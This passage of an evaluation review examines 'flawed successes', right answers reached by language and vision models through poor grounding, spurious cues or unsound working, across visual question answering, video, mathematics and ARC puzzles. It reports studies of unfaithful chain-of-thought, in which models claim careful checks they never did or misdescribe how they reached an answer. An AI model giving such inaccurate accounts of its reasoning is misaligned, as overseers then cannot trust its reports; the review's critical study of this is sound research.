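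Qwen's inconsistency counts against using a single flawed success as a warning. It made unsupported claims on 31 of the 256 prompts, but on 29 of these it did so in only one of its two attempts. An unsupported claim in one attempt was therefore a poor predictor of what Qwen would do on the same prompt again, even when nothing had changed.

### Familiar names and invented ones

A model may also answer from memory when it should be using the document it was given. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested this with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and 12 questions about each. They made 10 fictitious versions of each article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers, but kept the reasoning needed to answer each question the same. Rules kept each version coherent, so that, for example, the numbers of injured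 and dead still added up to the total casualties.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning effort and about 4.4 at its highest.

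Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason in some way that is more complicated than simple recall, but they have not identified how. If models were skipping the reasoning and giving memorised answers, then when they got a fictitious question wrong, they should often have given the answer to the original question, such as the real date of a Moon landing. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions. In Hidayat's experiment, by contrast, nearly all of LeNet's errors seem to have followed the old background.

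This is good evidence that models don't usually ignore the document and repeat stored facts, but recall may still play a part in their right answers. A model might recall the answer when it recognises the Apollo programme, but work from the text when every name is new. It would then lose accuracy on the fictitious version without giving the old answer. Replacing everything also removes most of what might prompt the model to recall the original facts.

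Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until they had replaced about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. They attribute this to a conflict between the altered text and what the models had memorized about the names left unchanged. If they are right, memorization could reduce accuracy more when a document changes a few facts about a familiar subject than when the whole subject is new.

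### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are usually stronger and cleaner than natural ones. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) found that the cue in benchmarks usually matches its class more than 95% of the time, and that real datasets have quite different patterns of bias. Hidayat acknowledges that the backgrounds fully determined the digit, whereas real cues are often only partly reliable. A model is more likely to rely on a cue that is nearly perfect in training, and reversing that cue afterwards does the most damage. The drop in these experiments is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what would happen with natural cues.

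Results from one planted cue may not apply to another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that best reduced reliance on cues in one benchmark could do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks were not meaningful measures. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

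*Escaping the SpuriVerse* looks for natural cues instead, starting from 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that a spurious cue might explain, such as mistaking someone walking with ski poles for a skier. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue and kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Fifteen models scored between 23% and 51% on the generated images with the cue, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

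These gaps are large partly because the researchers selected cases where the cue had a large effect. Only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors passed every check, although the true share could be higher because GPT-4o first had to identify the cue behind each error.

When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images that emphasised misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. They take this as a sign that models get some of their ordinary accuracy from using natural cues as shortcuts.

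## Visual question answering and video: grounding measured before the shift

Researchers who plant a cue know in advance what a model might wrongly rely on, but with ordinary photographs and videos they have to measure what it relies on. They have done this mostly in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, such as "What animal is on the sofa?" Some datasets mark the part of each image that contains the answer, so researchers can compare the evidence a model used with the evidence it needed.

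Visual question answering models often lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained two models on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. The smallest loss was 5.3 percentage points. But they didn't measure grounding, and some of the losses had causes other than poor grounding. Some models can only choose from a fixed list of answers, and with the list from one dataset, a perfect model would have scored only 32.3% on VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people. Human reviewers also accepted some answers that the automatic scoring had rejected, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A loss of accuracy after a shift therefore doesn't by itself show that the earlier right answers were badly grounded.

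### Hiding parts of the image

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, developed a measure called FPVG, after the "faithful and plausible visual grounding" in the title. Grounding is faithful if the model really used the evidence, and plausible if a person would have chosen the same evidence. The models they tested receive an image as a list of detected objects, so the researchers could remove objects from the list. Each model answered every question three times:

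- with all the objects;
- with only the relevant objects, meaning those the dataset marks as necessary for the answer;
- with only the irrelevant objects.

FPVG counts an answer as well grounded if the model gives the same answer when it gets only the relevant objects and a different answer when it gets only the irrelevant ones. Suppose a model says there is a cat on the sofa. It should still say "cat" when it gets only the cat and the sofa, and change its answer when it gets only the lamp and the rug. If it says "cat" all three times, it was probably guessing from the question. FPVG doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it can identify correct answers with poor grounding before the model fails.

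On GQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs, between 57% and 74% of right answers were flawed successes, meaning they were badly grounded, depending on the model. UpDn, a widely used model from 2018, got 58.0% of questions right when given all the objects and 44.3% when given only the irrelevant ones.

FPVG probably overcounts badly grounded answers. If a question asks about the colour of a football player's shirt, the dataset may mark one player as relevant and ignore teammates in the same shirt. A model that still gives the right colour after the marked player is removed from the image would fail the test, even if it used a teammate's shirt, which is valid evidence.

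For the shifted test, Reich and colleagues used GQA-101k, which rearranges GQA so that the common answers to each type of question differ from those in training. For example, "white" might be the usual answer to questions about colour in training but rare in the test. The table gives the number of right answers per wrong answer.

| Model | Well grounded, ordinary test | Well grounded, shifted test | Badly grounded, ordinary test | Badly grounded, shifted test |
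|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 1.35 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with HINT | 1.36 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| MAC | 1.44 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| MMN | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| VLR | 1.91 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

HINT and VisFIS are training methods meant to improve grounding. MAC and MMN are other neural networks. VLR follows fixed rules to find the answer and relies little on which answers are common.

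The ratios imply that UpDn got about 57% of its well-grounded answers and 53% of its badly grounded ones right on the ordinary test. After the shift, it got 44% and 30% right, a drop of about 14 points for well-grounded answers and 23 for badly grounded ones. The other four neural networks show the same pattern, but VLR hardly changed.

For an individual answer, bad grounding was a weak sign of error on the ordinary test and a stronger one on the shifted test. Good grounding multiplied UpDn's odds of being right by 1.2 before the shift and 1.8 after it. Still, more than half of its well-grounded answers on the shifted test were wrong.

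The two tests also contain different questions, and Reich and colleagues measured grounding separately on each. They didn't take a badly grounded right answer, change its image and see whether the model then failed. Their result helps identify which answers to doubt after the shift, but it is less useful to an auditor who has only the ordinary test.

The share of well-grounded answers, which that auditor could still use to compare models, would have been a poor guide to which one would lose the least accuracy after the shift. On the ordinary test, 25.1% of answers were well grounded with VisFIS and 17.5% with plain UpDn, yet their accuracy fell by almost the same amount after the shift (19.9 and 20.6 points). MMN lost only 15.8 points, with 18.7% of its answers well grounded. Across all six models, the correlation between grounding on the ordinary test and the loss of accuracy is −0.91, calculated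 from the published medians. Without VLR it is −0.12, so this one unusual model accounts for nearly all of the relation.

### Shifted tests that still reward shortcuts

A model can look at the right object and still misread it or misunderstand the question. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, make this part of a formal account of what a visual question should require:

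Right answer → sound reasoning ∧ good grounding

The arrow means that the answer can be right only if the reasoning is sound and the grounding is good. On a test that enforced this rule, no badly grounded answer would be right, so accuracy could not exceed the share of well-grounded answers. Grounding could still improve without any gain in accuracy, since the model's reasoning might still be poor.

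Reich and Schultz checked four shifted tests against the rule, and all four violated it by a wide margin. Right answers with bad grounding made up 28% to 40% of all questions, when there should have been almost none. On one test, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but only 23.5% of its answers were well grounded. About two thirds of its right answers were badly grounded.

This helps explain why earlier studies struggled to find a consistent relation between grounding and accuracy after a shift. Many shortcuts still worked after a shift meant to make them fail, so a model could raise its score with or without better grounding. Some answers counted as badly grounded under FPVG may also have been well grounded, because the metric has trouble with incomplete labels.

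Reich and Schultz then built a test called GQA-AUG that changes the evidence itself. They keep a question whose answer is an object, such as a cat, but edit the list of objects so that the cat becomes a dog, a bird or another animal. Badly grounded answers were right in only 3% to 6% of the edited cases.

They also retrained four of the models with infusion, a method that corrects the object lists in training so that the lists always contain accurate information relevant to the question.

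| Model | Accuracy, original images | Well-grounded answers, original images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| UpDn | 40.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 40.1% | 21.1% |
| LXMERT with infusion | 42.2% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| MAC with infusion | 40.8% | 42.8% | 63.9% |
| UpDn with infusion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| MMN with infusion | 43.8% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
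| VLR | 39.1% | 47.2% | 81.2% |

In this case, grounding predicted performance after the shift better than ordinary accuracy did. Across the nine rows, the share of well-grounded answers on the original images has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the edited ones, compared with −0.11 for ordinary accuracy.

This strongly supports measuring grounding, but only for one kind of shift. Reich and Schultz designed the test so that badly grounded answers would fail, and it doesn't show how often natural changes have the same effect. Infusion may also help for a simpler reason, because it gives models accurate object lists in training and the edited images come with accurate lists too. Grounding can't be the whole explanation, since MMN without infusion and LXMERT with it had similar grounding beforehand but scored 21.1% and 58.7% on the edited images.

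### Gains from looking in random places

If bad grounding causes failures, training a model to rely on the relevant parts of an image should make it more robust. Results from two methods that train models this way using human markings, HINT and SCR, seemed to confirm this. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, another dataset whose common answers change between training and test.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with markings that pointed to irrelevant or random parts of the image. The untreated model scored 40.1%. HINT raised this to 48.2% with human markings, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones. SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% with every kind of marking.

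Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra training goal stopped the models from fitting their training data so closely. The models lost some of their bias toward common answers, which helped once the common answers changed. HINT lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9% on the training data and from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same. They got nearly the same benefit on VQA-CPv2 (48.9% accuracy) by penalising the model for giving any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data.

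The human markings produced better grounding than the irrelevant and random ones, but no higher accuracy after the shift. Even with human markings, 70% of HINT's right answers and 80% of SCR's were badly grounded. The study doesn't refute the idea that good grounding protects a model, since none of these models were well grounded. But it means a better score after a shift is not evidence of better grounding.

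### The Step Grounding Rate

Rahman and colleagues make the most direct claim that grounding measured beforehand predicts robustness. Their Step Grounding Rate, or SGR, averages g, the share of a step's claims that the video supports, over the N steps of a model's written reasoning:

SGR = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

In one example, a model correctly answers "Red", but one of its three steps describes a person as crossing the street when the person is only walking. That step scores 0 and the others score 1, so the SGR is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

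Rahman and colleagues measured SGR on three benchmarks: STAR (questions about short video clips), R2R (following directions through buildings) and TEACh (multi-step household tasks). They then tested the same eight models on new kinds of actions and objects, unfamiliar houses and unfamiliar recipes.

The 0.83 correlation they report between SGR and retained accuracy could still come from stronger models doing better on both. The correlations below, calculated from the published results for the eight models, show how well SGR and ordinary accuracy each predict the points lost.

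| Benchmark | SGR and ordinary accuracy | SGR and points lost | Ordinary accuracy and points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.98 |
| R2R | 0.99 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| TEACh | 0.99 | −0.94 | −0.92 |

SGR and ordinary accuracy are almost interchangeable here, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have predicted the losses about as well. As with accuracy on the line, the models that did best before the shift also did best after it.

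Comparing models of the same size doesn't solve the problem, because SGR and accuracy on STAR still have a correlation above 0.99 among the five models with about 7 billion parameters. The reported correlation of 0.78 within this group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

A model that describes images more accurately will tend to do better on ordinary tests too, so it makes sense that grounding and accuracy rise together. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) checked the reasoning of InternVL3.5-8B, a small vision-language model, against photographs, with no shift involved. The model's answers were right 51.1% of the time when the image supported all the spatial evidence in its reasoning, and 34.4% when the image contradicted some of it.

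The figure of 0.83 is also hard to reproduce. Pooling the 24 published results gives a correlation of −0.68 between SGR and the points lost, and 0.95 between SGR and the share of accuracy retained. The 24 results come from only eight models, each counted three times, so they are much weaker evidence than results from 24 separate models would be.

Rahman and colleagues also say that whenever two models are within one point in accuracy, the one with the higher SGR loses 4% to 7% less. Video-LLaVA and InternVL2-7B are a counterexample on all three benchmarks. On STAR, InternVL2-7B has slightly higher accuracy (72.1% against 71.4%) and a higher SGR (63.8% against 62.1%), but it loses more (8.9 points against 8.6). InternVL2-7B also loses more on R2R (9.1 against 8.6) and on TEACh (7.5 against 7.2). These differences are small enough to be noise.

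The study's controls give good reason to think SGR measures whether the written steps match the video. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, for example by swapping left and right, the score fell by 26 to 41 points. Random steps scored only 18.3%. Three kinds of checking software ranked the models almost identically. Altering the video lowered SGR by 18.2% and rewording the question lowered it by only 3.1%, although both changes reduced accuracy by about 8%.

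None of those checks separates grounding from general ability. Rahman and colleagues try to do so with a partial correlation, which estimates how SGR relates to robustness among models with equal ordinary accuracy. They report a value of 0.68. Recalculated for each benchmark, it is 0.79 on STAR and 0.71 on TEACh, but −0.06 on R2R. Grounding may add some information beyond accuracy, but with eight models and two predictors this similar, the estimates depend on very small differences between models.

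### Cited evidence in newer video models

All eight of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer models test more directly whether an answer depends on the evidence, but mostly by removing or altering it. None of the studies below scores the grounding of a set of right answers and then checks whether those answers stay right under a natural shift.

Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, studied models that cite the stretch of video supporting their answer. They first tested whether models need the evidence marked in four existing benchmarks by deleting the marked stretch from each video and repeating the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The model still got about 90% right. Comparing a model's citations with these markings is therefore a poor way to find out what it used to answer.

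For their own benchmark, ReliaNeedle, the researchers inserted a short clip into a long, unrelated video and asked a question that only the clip could answer. When they removed the clip, the model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

They also created a measure called ReGAP. It compares how confident a model is in its answer after losing the stretch it cited and after losing random stretches of the same length. If p is the probability the model gives its answer, its confidence is the log-odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), and:

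ReGAP = average of (L without a random stretch − L without the cited stretch) / average size of L with the full video

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, so L is about 2.2. Its confidence stays at 90% when a random stretch is removed but drops to 50%, where L is 0, when the cited stretch is removed. ReGAP is then (2.2 − 0) / 2.2, or 1. If both deletions have the same effect, ReGAP is 0, and the cited stretch mattered no more to the model's confidence than the random one.

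Shu and colleagues compared ten models trained to cite evidence with the general-purpose models they were built on. Most of the ten were more accurate, but nine relied less on the stretches of video they cited. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.60 on ReGAP, and Video-Thinker, which builds on it, scored −0.01.

This creates a problem for anyone who audits right answers by reading the citations. VideoZoomer answered 64.3% of the questions correctly, but its cited stretch overlapped adequately with the inserted clip only 7.7% of the time. Since only the clip contained the answer, most of those right answers must have depended on it. An auditor would wrongly count many of them as flawed successes. (In some cases, the model may have cited a stretch that included the clip but was much too long.)

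The researchers also corrected wrong citations and let the models continue from there. Accuracy rose 22.6 points in a model they had trained to depend on its citations, but only 1.6 points in Video-Thinker. So better citations don't help much if the model isn't using them.

To create that dependence, Shu and colleagues selected 20,000 training examples that two other models could answer from the cited stretch alone but not without it. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples raised its ReGAP from 0.60 to 1.07 and its accuracy on a separate collection of video questions from 29.8% to 34.2%. Training it on 20,000 examples not selected this way lowered ReGAP to 0.42 and barely changed accuracy, which was 30.5%. This comparison is better evidence than a correlation between models because both runs used the same starting model and amount of data. But the accuracy gain was modest, and the separate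 collection wasn't designed as a shifted version of the training data.

### When bad grounding looks like robustness

If a change only hides the evidence, a badly grounded model may cope better than a well-grounded one. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that improve their own prompts and procedures while the underlying model stays fixed. A method called GEPA, which keeps revisions that produce more right answers, raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across three models. When the researchers blurred the whole image, 3.8 points of the gain remained.

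One question was what a bus was made of. The agent answered "metal" both before and after GEPA revised its prompt, but afterwards it marked a nearby bicycle as its evidence. The new prompt happened to use "metal" as an example answer for questions about materials. When the researchers blurred the image, the original agent switched to "rubber" or "plastic", while the revised one still answered "metal". In the formula c(q − q′), q′ stayed equal to q because the blur did not affect the cue in the prompt.

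*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests where the visual evidence arrives in pieces. Models gave 39% of their correct answers before receiving the evidence they needed. Counting only answers given after the evidence arrived would lower accuracy from 42% to 27%. The researchers warn that a model that can answer without the evidence may seem robust when an image is fragmented, delayed or degraded. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) likewise found that scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable when its researchers weakened the visual evidence.

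Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to grounding in *Composition, Not Conversation*. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69.3% of questions correctly and Qwen3.6-27B answered 73.6%, but they scored 0.35 and 0.65 for identifying the right evidence, where 1 is perfect.

### When the evidence changes

A badly grounded model is much more likely to fail when the new evidence calls for a different answer. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 687 pairs of images in which a small edit changes the right answer to the same question, for instance by changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. They tested 24 models and counted how many pairs each got entirely right. Among the pairs where a model got at least one image right, they also counted how often it gave the same answer to both.

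| Model | Both images right | Same answer to both, if at least one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

The newer models are far better at this. Kimi K2.6 rarely repeated an answer but solved fewer than half of the pairs, so a model can detect a change and still get the new answer wrong.

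A model's own earlier answer can also become a misleading cue. Zhu and colleagues showed some models the two images in each pair one after the other in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 49.3% of the pairs this way, compared with 80.2% when it saw the images separately.

Smaller models can fail almost completely when an image contradicts common knowledge. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. Qwen-3B was right about 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. Those right answers evidently depended more on what animals usually look like than on the picture, but the researchers could tell this only from the model's failures on the edited images.

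*LangForce* (2026) deliberately trained a robot-control model on images without the instructions it was supposed to follow, so the researchers knew from the start what evidence it lacked. Its training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model that also received the instructions, so it could match the recorded actions fairly well from visual cues. When they tested it in simulated scenes that looked different, its success rate was almost 0%. But the new scenes changed much more than those cues, so the missing instructions may not be the only reason it failed.

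Zhu and colleagues give one example of a flaw that was visible before the failure. A model made counting mistakes in its reasoning but still got the right answer, then repeated that answer after an edit had made it wrong. They didn't grade the reasoning across the rest of the benchmark, so they can't say whether right answers with such mistakes were more likely to fail than those without.

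## Mathematics and abstract puzzles: right answers with unsound working

In mathematics, a model usually writes out its working, so a reader can find a flaw behind a right answer before anyone changes the problem. But the written working may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition did.

### Counting flawed solutions

Automatic scoring usually ignores the working. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics and science. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference answer, however poor the reasoning. Their software treated equivalent forms, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, as the same number. Drawing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer raised the largest Minerva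 model's score on MATH, a collection of school problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether repeated sampling also gets rid of flawed successes, which are right answers with unsound working. They drew up to 256 solutions per problem from open models, used another model to help pick the best, and had people read the solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions, whether or not flawed successes were counted as correct, but the gap between the two accuracy figures remained.

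Flawed successes were more common on harder problems, and in general-purpose models than in models specialised for mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower rate of flawed successes than Llama-3.1-70B, a general model more than 40 times its size. In one solution to a problem from the AIME, an invitational contest for American high-school students, the Llama model listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and then simplifying it. It never wrote the formula down, but it gave the right answer, 245.

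Some ways of scoring repeated attempts reward luck. The measure pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. If an attempt has a probability p of being right by luck, the chance of at least one lucky answer is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer through flawed working, the chance that at least one does so is 47% for 64 attempts and 92% for 256. Wang and colleagues found that such answers affected pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, much more than they affected picking a single best solution.

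Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with an outcome reward and gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. The model reached the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems. It did so with sound working for only 26.7% of all the problems, as judged by another model.

Human annotators also read 859 right answers from this model and from a version that Mang and colleagues had rewarded for its reasoning. They judged the working flawed in about 35% of these answers, but the share varied a lot between problem sets. The percentages below come from the published counts.

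| Problems | Right answers read | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (a sample from MATH) | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| AMC 2023 (the contest that leads to the AIME) | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems) | 236 | 124 (53%) |

These shares depend on how strict the annotators are. Wang and colleagues let annotators overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted such errors as flaws. A count that includes harmless slips is a worse guide to which answers would fail on a changed problem.

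### Which flaws should matter on a changed problem

Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws in Qwen3-4B's right answers into six types. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column gives a suggested change that should expose each flaw.

| Type | Times found | Example | Change that should expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | A version whose answer the model can't recall |
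| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way | Almost any change to the numbers |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | Fixing one side so that the largest triangle is no longer equilateral |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | Asking whether n² + n + 41 is always prime, which is true up to n = 39 but not for 40 |
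| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without requiring x to be positive | A problem with a negative solution, which this step would lose |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | Asking for x itself |

Miracle steps and coincidences, about a third of the total, are the most worrying because nothing in the working supports the answer. More than half of the flaws are unchecked assumptions, generalisations or preconditions, which should cause a failure only if they don't hold for the new problem. A slip that doesn't affect the answer may never cause a failure.

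Whether a calculation error changes the final answer can depend on which quantity the problem requires. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the cube root of 2 is written as a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), where the letters are positive whole numbers, and the task is to find b. The model needed the whole-number part of 3.847. It miscalculated the number as 3.318 but still got b = 3. If the task had been to find c, the same error would have given 3 instead of 1.

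An answer that is right by coincidence can also stay right through more changes to the problem than expected. In another problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. Qwen3-4B counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because any point returns to its starting position after two rounds, and therefore also after six.

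If the problem had five rounds, the same method would give (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3). With six rounds, or any other multiple of three, the method works for every starting point, so an auditor who varied only the coordinates would never expose the error.

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound working. Annotators found flawed working behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates apply only to problems selected because they tend to produce flawed solutions, and each model had one attempt per problem. The figure for o4-mini may be too high because its solutions were very brief, which made their reasoning hard to assess.

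The published examples from these models are mostly gaps in otherwise sensible solutions. One problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. Claude found the right pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared that there was only one. GPT-5 simplified the same equation without considering that a denominator could be zero. These gaps would matter if the equation had a second solution or the denominator were zero.

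### Testing for recalled answers

A miracle step could mean that the model remembered the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B give a final answer without any working. They used beam search, which follows many likely continuations at once, to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where its working had other flaws.

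Mang and colleagues argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve without written working, since it gets fewer than 20% right in one attempt even with it. Blind guessing is also unlikely to explain the result. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions, yet the model produced the right answer about as often on both. They therefore consider memorisation a likely contributor, but acknowledge that they have found only a correlation.

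Sixty-four guesses is a lot, though. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the guesses included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. Two fifths of 2024 is 809.6, so the model may have been trying simple fractions of 2024 rather than recalling the answer. Guesses like that could still work if the number changed.

The comparison of 83% with 63% also omits problems that the model solved soundly. If the right answer was usually among the candidates for those too, the test provides little evidence about flawed reasoning. A more direct test of recall is to change the details and look for the old answer. Tighidet and colleagues rarely found the old answer with their fictitious articles.

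### The threshold behind a high count

The range of 50% to 69% in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* depends on how the paper scored each solution. Three language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

This rule treats similar mistakes differently depending on how many steps the model writes. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed. A five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.8 and passes, even if the wrong step is the one that matters. Because each mistake lowers the average less in a longer solution, the paper's suggested explanation for the 69% rate is doubtful. It attributes the rate to Qwen-2.5-7B writing longer solutions and so having more chances to make mistakes.

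Of the thresholds tested between 0.7 and 0.9, 0.8 best balanced catching flawed reasoning against avoiding false alarms. That is a reasonable way to set an alarm, but a different threshold would change the share of answers counted as flawed. The rates also varied with the task, from 44% for Mistral-7B on grade-school arithmetic to 84% for Qwen-2.5-7B on questions that combine facts from several documents.

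One of the paper's examples shows why even an obvious error may not predict failure. Asked for 15% of 80, a model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12, which is the right answer. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model must have got 12 another way. If it actually multiplied by 0.15 and described it wrongly, it could do just as well with other numbers. The paper didn't test its models on changed problems.

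### Giving the model the same problem again

A flaw in a model's reasoning is a more useful warning if it recurs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested whether flaws recur, using problems from the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. They looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which a model reaches its answer through a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it.

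In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded that there are no solutions for n ≥ 2. The answer, n = 1, is right, but in a separate conversation the same model recognised that its conclusion about n ≥ 2 did not follow from its working.

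Arcuschin and colleagues used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A language model checked each important step of the right solutions with eight yes-or-no questions, and a person reviewed every solution it flagged. Shortcuts were on average 17 percentage points less common in models that reason at length before answering than in other models from the same developers. Shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions can't be the whole explanation.

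For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 13 of 69 right answers (18.8%) contained a shortcut. The researchers had the model solve each of those 13 problems twice more, and 17 of the 26 new solutions (65%) contained a shortcut. They conclude that the model consistently takes shortcuts on certain problems.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 18.8% covers only right answers and the 65% includes wrong ones. Of the 13 new solutions that were right, 5 (38%) had a shortcut. That is still about twice the original rate, but it is weak evidence with so few solutions.

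Only 5 of the 17 new solutions with a shortcut were right, compared with 8 of the 9 without one, so a shortcut was a strong sign of a wrong answer in the same attempt. It is harder to tell whether a shortcut predicts failure in later attempts. Claude had originally solved all of these problems but got only half of the new attempts right, even though nothing had changed. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked successes from a set in which Claude solved only about a third of the problems. They didn't rerun the problems it had solved soundly, so it isn't clear whether those successes would have been more stable.

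### Right grids from unintended rules

Abstract puzzles let researchers compare a model's rule with the one the designer intended. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

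In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models ConceptARC's 480 test grids and asked for the finished grid and the rule for each. They classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples).

The models usually received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and many of their unintended rules used those digits. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the numbering of the colours is arbitrary.

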